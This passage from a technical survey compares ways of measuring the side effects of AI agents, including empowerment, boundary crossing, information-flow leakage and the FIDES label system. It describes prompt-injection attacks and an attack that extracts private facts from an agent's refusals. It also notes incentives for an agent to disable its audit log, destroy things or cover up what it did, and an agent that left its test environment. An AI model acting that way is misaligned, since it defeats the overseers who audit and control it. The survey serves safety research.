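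That version would suit an agent that handles confidential data, but it has drawbacks. The agent needs a reasonable idea of who is affected and what they want. Using the starting state as the baseline also brings interference back. Because the calculation comes at the end of the run, an agent that expects a bad result may put off finishing. The paper proves that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, later rewards count in full, and the agent always has some way to finish.

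### Use with language-model agents

To apply AUP exactly, a designer would have to estimate how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal across an entire office's email, databases and colleagues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists this as one of AUP's three limitations. The others are that AUP has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

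Its own method keeps AUP's formula but replaces each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. For example, if a confidentiality overseer scores doing nothing at 9 out of 10 and emailing the key at 1, the leak adds 8 to the penalty. No one has to work out what the agent could still achieve. But the penalty also grows when an overseer scores an action higher than the default, so the method penalizes improvements too.

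One test of the method used text adventure games in which people had labelled unethical moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the player earned about as much reward as before. With a target of 5%, it fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped from 54 to 39.5, not far above the 35 earned by always choosing the safest move. In a coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger model's rate of deliberately flawed work close to the chosen limit.

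The weight of the penalty rises after each violation and falls after each safe step. In the game with a 10% target, a violation raised it by 0.09 and a safe step lowered it by 0.01. This works only if someone or something notices the violations. An unnoticed leak counts as a safe step and makes the system slightly less cautious. According to the paper, the method is also poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

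In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) keep only the idea of reversibility. They observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluation, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does, rather than in training. They label each of an agent's tools by whether it reads data, changes it in a way someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it. The agent must ask the user before any irreversible action. Small models learned to do this with the tools they had trained on, but often failed to ask when the tools were new.

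*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring agents' actions, comes closer to an impact measure. It defines a side effect as a change to something on an agreed list, compared with doing nothing, that the agent cannot quickly and freely reverse by itself. The list includes databases, security permissions and messages to third parties. Emailing the key would count because messages are on the list, even though the agent's own options are unchanged. Emailing the thank-you note would also count, and the definition alone does not show which email is worse.

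## Measuring an agent's influence in bits

Attainable utility preservation counts only abilities relevant to the designer's list of goals. A designer can avoid needing a list by counting how many different futures the agent could bring about. This approach is attractive for software agents because it covers changes to mailboxes and databases as easily as changes to physical objects such as vases.

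### Empowerment

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising influence because a designer may want to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. In their example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. An agent that corrects spelling mistakes on a website should not hold the administrator's password. Carrying the bucket or holding the password does no damage in itself, so a measure of damage would not detect either.

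The best-known measure of this kind of influence is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state of its surroundings:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action and S′ is the later state. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, which for a cable is the most information it could carry. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the channel's input and the later state of the world is its output.

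Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the buttons always work, the mutual information between the agent's action and the outcome depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is.

| How the agent chooses | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always presses "on" | 0 bits |
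| Presses "on" nine times in ten | 0.47 bits |
| Presses each button half the time | 1 bit |

The largest value is 1, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons turned the lamp on, the empowerment would be 0 bits. If each button had its own lamp and the agent could press either, both or neither, there would be four possible outcomes and the empowerment would be 2 bits.

Empowerment depends on the agent's situation, not its behaviour, so a careful agent and a reckless one in front of the same panel get the same score. This suits the worry about the bucket, but it also means that pressing a button scores no worse than leaving it alone unless the press changes what the agent can do next.

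The score also depends on how finely the designer distinguishes outcomes. A dimmer with 256 settings gives the agent 8 bits if every brightness counts as a different state, and 1 bit if only "on" and "off" do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) addresses this problem by fixing a resolution in advance. The model used for the calculation also affects the score. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate empowerment from the observations an agent anticipates, so an agent that doesn't know a wall switch controls a freezer gets no score for being able to turn the freezer off.

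Researchers usually reward agents for increasing their empowerment, which leads the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with a key has more because it can soon affect things outside. Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting empowerment from the reward instead.

### A million houses and a notebook

Counting bits does not quite work as a measure of an agent's influence. If an agent can either press a button that cuts the power to a million houses or leave it alone, the button adds at most one bit, the same as a lamp the agent can turn on or off.

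Now suppose someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. The agent's actions then completely determine what the notebook says, so its empowerment is as high as it can be. If the agent picks one of 1,024 nonsense words each minute, the notebook records 10 bits a minute, or 4,800 bits over an eight-hour day. By this measure, the notebook matters 4,800 times as much as the power cut. Amodei and colleagues concluded that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much impact it has.

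Most software agents already have such a notebook, because auditors need a log of what the agents do. A penalty on empowerment would count the log as influence, which would give the agent a reason to switch it off.

The penalty also creates an incentive to destroy things. An agent that can reach an intact vase can either leave it whole or break it, and this choice contributes up to one bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes the choice, so an agent penalized for its empowerment at every step could reduce its total penalty by breaking the vase early. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) repeats the warning about such incentives. In an office, an agent could lower its penalty by giving up its access to the customer database, which would be welcome, or by destroying the database.

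A designer could instead penalise an agent for reducing its empowerment. The agent would then have no reason to break the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues found another flaw. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reliably reach, not on which ones. If an agent takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, the vase breaks at the end of the belt, yet the number of reachable states may be unchanged. An agent that overwrites 10,000 customer records with invented customers can still edit 10,000 records afterwards, so its empowerment hardly falls.

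### How much it matters that the AI was on

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed two measures that also treat impact as a matter of information, but ask what an observer could learn from the fact that someone switched the AI on. With X and ¬X again standing for the AI being on and off, the first measure is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Each u′ is a utility function, which scores how good a future is, and E is the expected score. S is a set of other facts about the world. The maximum is over a large collection of utility functions and all sets of facts. If the AI has little impact, learning that it was on should make little difference to any expected score.

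Suppose one utility function counts the tonnes of fresh food that reach the shops tomorrow, and the AI turns off the cold store. If S includes the fact that the store is full, learning that the AI was on lowers the expected score by 40. If S leaves this out and the store is equally likely to be full or empty, the expected score falls by only 20. Taking the maximum over S selects the larger figure.

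This measure can give a one-bit command a high score because it counts what depends on the command. But the maximum compares functions with different units, so the designer has to put them all on a common scale. If the food function counts kilograms, for example, the fall is 40,000 instead of 40. The designer also has to choose the functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could select a class of functions likely to include everything people care about, with other functions added in case of gaps. They exclude any function that directly rewards the AI for being on or off.

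The second measure is how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London. If nobody today could tell from all the evidence whether that person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

To quantify this, they imagine an ideal observer with access to all the data in the world at some later date, perhaps 50 years on. The observer examines a growing random sample of the data until the evidence favours "on" or "off" by more than ten to one, which takes about 3.3 bits of evidence. The observer needs four records if each one doubles the odds that the AI was on, but 232 if each raises the odds by only 1%. No such observer exists, so the AI has to estimate this number in advance.

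As printed, their R is the share of the data the observer needs, so R is larger when the AI is harder to detect. Putting it into U = u − μR would penalise the AI for leaving few traces, so a designer would have to reverse it, for example by using 1 − R.

How detectable an agent's actions are is only weakly related to how much harm they do. An agent that adds a cheerful line to the bottom of every company email leaves thousands of traces, while one that leaks a key to a discreet thief may leave hardly any. An agent can also lower its measured impact by covering up what it did, as the painter does when it tricks the owner of the pink car into not noticing the paint. Any sensible answer from the AI is strong evidence that it was on, so Armstrong and Levinstein let the designer exempt the answer from the measure.

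### Why the standard comparison is infinite

Information theory has a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. A designer might let P be the probabilities of different futures with the AI off, let Q be their probabilities with it on, and use D as the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein explain that this fails because, given that the AI is on, any world in which it is off has a probability of zero. The formula therefore divides by zero, and D is infinite before the AI has done anything. The penalty is the same whether the AI writes a poem or wrecks a power grid, so it can't guide the AI's choices. They suggest looking for a related divergence with an upper limit but leave open whether one would work.

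Comparing only selected facts avoids the problem in many cases. In the earlier cold-store example, the agent's command lowers the chance of a frozen store at 6 a.m. from 99% to 1%, and D is about 6.5 bits. If the command makes a warm store certain, D is infinite again. A vase with the same probabilities of being whole would also give about 6.5 bits, because the divergence measures how strongly the two forecasts differ and does not measure how much food is at stake.

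### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome of every action, and nobody has these probabilities for an agent that browses the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026, ICML) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what agents did.

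EELMA estimates "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and what follows. It doesn't search for the way of choosing actions that would maximize this information, so a switch the agent never touches adds nothing to its score.

The method takes a web page the agent saw, the agent's next action, and a page from later in the same recorded run. One neural network is given only the first page and has to pick out the real later page from a batch that includes pages from other runs. A second network does the same task but is also given the action. If the action makes the later page easier to pick out, the action probably influenced what happened. The estimate of influence is the average difference between the two networks' scores for the real later page.

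A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation give the networks similar inputs. Song and colleagues tested this in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the correct values. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When the researchers reworded the descriptions of the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that simply counts outcomes.

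They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, with four models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four kinds of site (a code-sharing site, a forum and a shop's administration pages), estimated empowerment had correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with how well the models did their tasks. It had no relationship with performance on the shop's public site, possibly because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all four kinds of site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with no more than 0.16 for simpler measures such as how many different pages an agent visited.

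Song and colleagues wanted to measure capability, so these correlations are with task success and do not show that EELMA detects side effects. They are a problem for an impact penalty, because if R rises whenever the task score u rises, subtracting R penalises the agent for doing its job well.

EELMA looks more useful as an alarm. In one test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel, which it did in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The difference came mainly from the passwords, since the gap between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score comes from errors in the approximation, and the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score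 alone.

EELMA identified passwords as important without their being labeled that way, because entering the right one changed what the agent could do next. Comparing files would probably show little, because logging in need not alter any customer record. But EELMA learned from a collection of runs that already included logins, so a company would need many recorded runs from its own systems before relying on EELMA as an alarm.

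Two of EELMA's failures resemble the notebook example. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls. Each produced a different error message, so the agent's action predicted what it would see next, which raised the score. The smallest models scored highest, although no model completed more than 7% of the tasks. In the corresponding airline test, where the models completed 28–34% of the tasks, larger models scored higher, as expected.

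The other failure involved the forum, where Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation site in about 40% of its runs and browsed the real web, including the real Reddit. The variety of pages raised its score even as it failed its tasks. The score alone does not distinguish an agent that leaves its test environment from one that produces a string of error messages, though an auditor might still welcome the result because an agent that leaves deserves attention.

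Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment misses an agent's indirect influence over the beliefs, decisions and actions of others. The networks receive the same pages that the agent sees. If the agent emails a manager and the manager cancels a project a week later, the cancellation may not appear in the record of the run, even though persuasion may be among an agent's largest effects.

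### When the agent responds to its surroundings

Ordinary mutual information has no direction, so it can't distinguish an agent that influences events from one that reacts to them. Suppose an agent marks a support ticket as urgent whenever the customer uses the word "urgent". The marks and the messages share a lot of information, but the customers are influencing the agent.

Directed information deals with this by respecting the order of events. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives a version that Capdepuy used in 2011 to redefine empowerment. In slightly simpler notation, it is

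I(A → O) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Oₜ is what the agent observes after its action Aₜ. Each term counts only the information about Oₜ that the actions so far add to the earlier observations. In the ticket example, the marks add no information about the customers' next messages beyond what the customers' earlier messages gave, so the total is zero.

Running the same calculation from observations to actions measures how much the environment influences the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) calls this plasticity and proves that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. The agent is part of the environment of anyone who reads its emails, so in principle the formula also covers information entering a person.

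Directed information misses the influence of fully predictable actions. It depends on variation in what the agent does, so it is zero for an agent that always turns off the cold store at night. An observer who already knows what the agent will do learns nothing from watching it. EELMA's effective empowerment has the same weakness. The original definition of empowerment avoids it by taking a maximum over what the agent could have done.

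### The power that people keep

Researchers can also apply these measures to the people an agent affects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures the harm an assistant does to a bystander by how much empowerment the bystander loses. This would address one limitation of attainable utility preservation, which protects only what the agent can achieve.

It still matters whether the influence people keep is any use to them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with attaining goals. They start from a set of possible goals and estimate, for each one, the probability C that a person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

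log₂ Σ C²

where the sum is over all the goals. (The exponent can vary, but they consider 2 a natural choice.) Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options, so four goals with a 50% chance each count as much as one certain goal.

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how this measure relates to empowerment. The link is "goal revelation", which is how many bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. For goals that exclude one another, they proved that

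floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

The lower bound on a person's empowerment rises with their power, so people with a lot of power must have at least fairly high empowerment. High empowerment does not guarantee a lot of power, because each quantity in the chain can be large while the one before it is zero.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. Under the first arrangement, a robot blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. At each move the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options, or 3 bits per move and 9 bits in total. Under the second, the switches don't work but the person can reach any of the goals. Reaching one of four goals at one of three moves, or reaching none, gives only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore more than 5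 bits higher under the first arrangement, even though the person can't reach any goal.

A company's agent could exploit this by locking a customer out of an account and offering dozens of colour settings for the login page, which might raise the customer's empowerment.

Goal revelation can mislead too. Suppose a menu has two options and delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires so that each option delivers the other, the person never gets what they chose, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out what the person wanted just as well as before.

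Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments that excluded both traps, each with 50 states. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on which state was best in only 58% of them.

### Scoring the four test actions

If each test action is treated as a yes-or-no choice about whether to take it, its empowerment score is at most one bit. The table also shows the score when the agent can choose one further detail, using invented numbers where needed.

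| Test action | Yes-or-no choice | Further detail | Score with that detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | At most 1 bit | Which of 1,000 places the largest piece lands in | About 10 bits |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | At most 1 bit | What to write over the records | Up to 80 million bits |
| (c) Leaked key | At most 1 bit | Which of 1,000 outsiders receives it | About 10 bits |
| (d) Cold store | At most 1 bit | Which minute of the night to send the command | About 9 bits |

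When each of the four actions is treated as a yes-or-no choice, they all get the same score, so the measure cannot rank them. The score for leaking the key falls to zero if the description of the world leaves out what outsiders know.

Adding details breaks the tie, but the resulting ranking is unhelpful. The cold store ranks last because a command to switch something off offers few choices. The table ranks first because it can hold 80 million bits, and it would score the same if it held random test data that the company had meant to delete.

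Scoring what the agent actually does makes the problem worse. An agent that turns off the cold store one night in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits per night. One that turns it off on a random half of nights gets 1 bit, and one that turns it off every night gets zero.

### Weighting bits by what depends on them

An obvious fix is to weight bits by how much they matter. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) develops a general method for separating meaningful bits from meaningless ones. In one example, an animal-like system has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. The mutual information is 1,001 bits, but only one is meaningful.

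To find the meaningful information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble part of the information a system has and calculate whether it still survives as well. They repeat this to find the smallest amount of information that preserves its chances of survival. In a simulation with five possible locations for the food, the agent had 2.32 bits about where it was. Three of the locations were close enough for the agent to eat without searching, so it did not need to tell them apart, and only 1.37 bits were meaningful. They also divide the benefit of the information by the number of bits, and call the result "bang-per-bit".

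This method handles the notebook well. It gives the nonsense words zero weight because scrambling them would harm nobody, and it gives a high weight to the signal that keeps a cold store running because scrambling it would spoil food.

For the test actions, however, the weights alone determine the ranking. Suppose the vase is worth €100 and the food €200,000. Each action carries one bit, so the weighted scores are 100 and 200,000, and the designer could have ranked the actions by price without measuring bits. Bits still help to identify which signals other things depend on.

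The prices are value judgements, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped to avoid goals that an outsider assigns. They use a system's own survival instead, which they define as its ability to keep itself in an orderly physical state. But someone still has to choose the system and the length of time. Switching off a cold store harms the company but helps the bacteria in the food, which also maintain themselves. A designer who weights the signal by the company's survival has therefore chosen the company's interests over the bacteria's. A leak that humiliates thousands of customers without endangering anyone's survival might also get no weight.

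Heitzig and Potham's measure involves fewer judgements of this kind. Suppose the 40 tonnes of food were for 10,000 shoppers, each of whom could reliably attain eight goals, including buying their usual food. A shopper who loses one of the eight goals loses about 0.19 bits of power, so together the shoppers lose roughly 1,900 bits. The vase's owner also loses one goal of eight, or about 0.19 bits. The cold store now ranks far above the vase without anyone having to set a price on either.

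That ranking comes from counting people and treating all their goals as equal, so a vase owner's goal of displaying flowers counts as much as a shopper's goal of eating dinner. It also depends on the choice to add up the losses. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with little power, because they want an AI to avoid taking options from those who have few. Under their formula, spoiling food meant for a food bank would count for more than spoiling the same amount meant for a luxury hotel, if the hotel's guests had more options to begin with.

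## Measuring information that crosses a boundary

Empowerment counts an agent's choices and does not account for what a message contains, so a designer cannot use it to rank a leaked key above a broken vase. A designer who worries about leaks can instead measure where information goes. One way is to treat a person or company as having an inside and an outside, and to count the bits that cross the boundary without going through the normal channels. Another, from computer security, is to measure how much an outsider learns about a particular secret.

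### Inside, outside and the boundary between them

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worked out a definition of boundaries that covers cells and people and extends to companies. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, splits the state of the world at each moment into four parts. For a company that manages customers' accounts, they might be:

- V, the interior, which Critch calls the "viscera": the company's records and what its staff are thinking.
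- P, the passive boundary, through which the outside affects the interior: the inbox and the phones.
- A, the active boundary, through which the interior affects the outside: outgoing letters and payments.
- E, the environment: everything else, including the customers.

To count as a living system in Critch's sense, the company must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

Ideally, influence would enter only through P and leave only through A. Infiltration measures how much gets in some other way:

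Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here t is one moment and t+1 is the next. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. "Agg" combines the values for all moments, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

Suppose an observer already knows the company's records, inbox and outgoing mail. Infiltration is how much better the observer could predict the company's next records and actions by also knowing what is happening outside the company.

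Suppose a customer is equally likely to want bills sent home or to work, and emails the company to say which. A minute later, a clerk updates the record. The record now shares one bit with the customer's wishes, but infiltration is zero because the observer has already seen the email in the inbox, so knowing the customer's wishes tells the observer nothing more about the record. If a hacker instead picks one of the two addresses at random and changes the record directly, the inbox contains no clue to the change, and infiltration is one bit.

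The senses work like the inbox. A shout changes what a listener thinks, but it arrives through the ears, which are part of P.

Exfiltration is the same idea in the other direction:

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

It is high if what happens outside the company comes to depend on what happens inside it in ways that the company's letters and payments do not explain, for example because someone has hidden a microphone in the boardroom.

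### Crossings that the system agrees to

During an operation under anaesthetic, changes in the patient's body depend on the surgeon and not on anything the patient perceives, so infiltration is high even though the patient agreed to the operation. Critch therefore distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey exchange DNA. Alex does not violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision-making keeps working and leads Bailey to open it. The formula counts the bits either way, so someone has to check for consent separately.

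Consent also has a scope. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022) describes a homeowner who lets in an electrician to fix a thermostat. If the electrician makes the thermostat send messages from the homeowner's email account, that is a violation, even though the electrician has touched only electrical equipment. Similarly, a software agent given access to a mailbox for one task has consent to use it only for that task.

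The same post applies boundaries to impact measures, suggesting that an agent has done "too much" when it violates the boundary of something living or life-supporting, for example by invading someone's privacy or moving a company's money without permission. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Outside observers can often find a boundary by counting bits, but must infer preferences from behaviour.

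If this worked, designers could measure impact with fewer judgements about what people value. But consent is hard to define without mentioning preferences. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a post that builds on Critch's work, noted that cells themselves often let viruses in, as they do nutrients. The commenter could not distinguish the two cases without referring to what the cell prefers. Similarly, an office worker who opens an infected attachment lets the malware in.

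### Moving boundaries, rare events and lies

An agent's boundary can move, so a fixed set of variables may not pick out the agent. If the variables describe small regions of space and a grasshopper might hop left or right, no fixed set of regions contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else in both cases. The same problem arises when a company moves its records to another firm's servers.

A researcher known as davidad replied in the same discussion that boundaries divide a causal model of the world, not physical space. The model can have a variable for "the customer records, wherever they are", which follows them to the new servers. This handles the move, but the designer must already know what to follow, so the formula can't be relied on to find the boundary.

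A second problem is that mutual information depends on how often things happen, as with the agent that turned off the cold store only on some nights. The formula therefore needs a probability for every possible history of the world. If nobody tried to get into a database with no password last year, an auditor who used that year's logs might conclude that its boundary was perfect.

The remedy is to ask what would happen if someone did try. davidad's definition of piercing a boundary takes a similar approach. An action pierces a boundary if it makes a model of that boundary worse at predicting events than it would have been without the action. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts, because a normal model predicts that people can walk out into the street.

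Lies are harder to deal with. If a caller falsely tells a clerk that a customer has died and the clerk closes the account, infiltration is zero because the lie came in by phone, as the truth would have. davidad thought that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, but that damaging sounds and certain stimuli far outside normal experience would. Asked about showing someone an advertisement that leads to a bad trade, davidad answered "maybe" and called this a weak point of the concept. One suggested fix was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, which would rule out most of the work that companies want from software agents. Another was to add a separate test for deception, which would require modeling what people believe.

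Secrets can also leave by an approved route. In test action (c), the key goes out in an email, which is part of the active boundary. Once an observer knows the email's contents, also knowing the company's interior doesn't improve the prediction of what the outsider will receive, so measured exfiltration is zero. A measure that counts this leak has to depend on who receives the information and what it reveals.

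### How much an outsider learns

Quantitative information flow measures a leak by how much it reduces an attacker's uncertainty about a secret. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) defines it as the difference between the uncertainty before and after the attacker observes something:

leakage = H(S) − H(S | O)

S is the secret and O is what the attacker observes. If every 128-bit key is equally likely, the outsider in test action (c) starts with 128 bits of uncertainty. After reading the email, the outsider has none, so the leakage is 128 bits.

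Compare this with a cash machine that rejects one guess at a four-digit PIN. If all 10,000 PINs were equally likely, 9,999 remain, and the leakage is

log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 9,999 ≈ 0.00014 bits

The leaked key scores almost 900,000 times as much as a rejected PIN guess. Before the machine responds, the guess has a higher expected leakage, about 0.0015 bits, because a correct guess would reveal the whole PIN.

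The score also depends on what the attacker already knew. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) explains that the leakage is zero for someone who already knows the password, because they have no uncertainty to reduce. Emailing the key to an outsider who already has it would therefore add nothing to R.

Average leakage can hide a serious risk. Suppose one faulty program reveals an entire 128-bit key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing, while another always reveals the first 16 bits. Both leak 16 bits on average, but only the first ever gives an attacker access, because the second still leaves 112 bits to guess, which is infeasible.

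*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes an alternative based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. It expresses that chance as min-entropy, the number of times 1 must be halved to reach it. The first program raises the chance to about one in eight, or 3 bits of min-entropy, so it leaks 125 of the 128 bits. The second still leaks 16. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) notes that min-entropy and ordinary entropy agree when every value is equally likely, so emailing the whole key counts as 128 bits under either measure.

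Both versions can go wrong if the attacker starts with a false belief. Suppose an attacker is 98% sure that a password is "apple" and gives "pear" and "plum" 1% each. The password is "plum". The attacker tries "apple", fails, and now thinks the other two are equally likely. Uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so the formula gives a negative leakage, although the attacker is much closer to the truth. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) uses a similar password checker to argue for measuring the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs. The probability the attacker gives to "plum" has risen fifty-fold, a gain of about 5.6 bits.

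Quantitative information flow avoids the notebook problem that affects empowerment. A log of an agent's nonsense words contains no information about the key, so it scores zero no matter how long it is. But the designer has to list the secrets and estimate what outsiders already know about them.

### Labels that follow the data

These calculations need a precise description of how an output depends on a secret, which nobody has for a language model that reads a hundred emails and writes a summary. Security researchers therefore often use the simpler method of attaching labels to data. A program outside the model carries the labels along and checks them before the agent acts.

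*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is labelled untrusted too.

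Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES can apply two rules:

- The agent may send data only to people whom its label allows to read it.
- The agent may take an action with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.

The second rule defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email with a command to forward the user's mail.

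Labels tend to spread because a model's answer might depend on anything it has read, so the cautious choice is to give every answer the strictest label found on any of that material. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion". An agent that has read one untrusted email could then do almost nothing. FIDES reduces the problem by putting untrusted text in a named container and showing the main model only the name. The model can call a tool to send "email 1" to a manager without reading the email. If the task depends on whether the email contains a meeting request, a second model with no tools can read the text. When that second model may answer only yes or no, at most one bit of untrusted information reaches the main model.

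Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks with prompt injections in the data. They left out the yes-or-no restriction because few of the tasks needed it. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
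| No label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. For example, many banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the second rule forbids.

Later systems lose less. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, told the agent about the labels and rules so it could plan around them. If an email contains ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Planning this way cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, deal with tools that read a confidential file and email it in a single step.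 A check on what the agent has read so far would let this through, so their system checks the label the data will have after the step. They observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks.

Newer models also resist these attacks better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran two secure agent designs with the checks turned off, and every model it tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks. Label checks therefore add less protection against this type of prompt injection today than the 152 successful attacks on GPT-4o suggest.

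An impact measure, however, is mainly meant to catch an agent's own mistakes, and the choice of rule affects which mistakes it catches. Kolluri and colleagues allow an outgoing message if it satisfies either rule, reasoning that a user may have good grounds for releasing private data. This would allow an agent that has read only trusted text to email the key by mistake. To prevent test action (c), a designer has to apply the rule about readers to every outgoing message and handle legitimate exceptions separately.

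Labels can also miss information that nobody writes down. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools an agent uses may infer something about the data behind its choices. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar weakness into an attack. An outsider gives the agent a list that mixes true and invented facts about a person and asks it to tidy the list. The agent refuses to delete the true facts, so the outsider learns which entries are true. If the list has 20 entries, each equally likely to be true or invented, the refusals reveal up to 20 bits even though the agent has written nothing.

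Their own defence labels each record with its owner and checks everything the agent writes or shares. Across their tests, agents using it leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the private items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

An impact measure has to be a number, but a label check only gives a yes or a no. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each labelled input. If an agent has read both the key and a weather forecast and then writes "take an umbrella", a fixed label marks the message as secret, even though the estimate of its information about the key would be zero bits. A designer could then set R to the number of secret bits that reach people who are not allowed to read them.

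### Scoring the four test actions

The table uses that version of R, and also shows whether the two FIDES rules would block each action.

| Test action | Secret bits reaching outsiders | Would the rules block it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | 0 | Only if untrusted text led to it |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | 0 | Only if untrusted text led to it |
| (c) Leaked key | 128 | Yes, if the reader rule always applies |
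| (d) Cold store | 0 | Only if untrusted text led to it |

Measuring the information that crosses a boundary ranks the leaked key first, which the earlier measures did not. An unrequested thank-you note scores zero because it reveals no secret. Relative reachability without weights could not distinguish the note from the leak.

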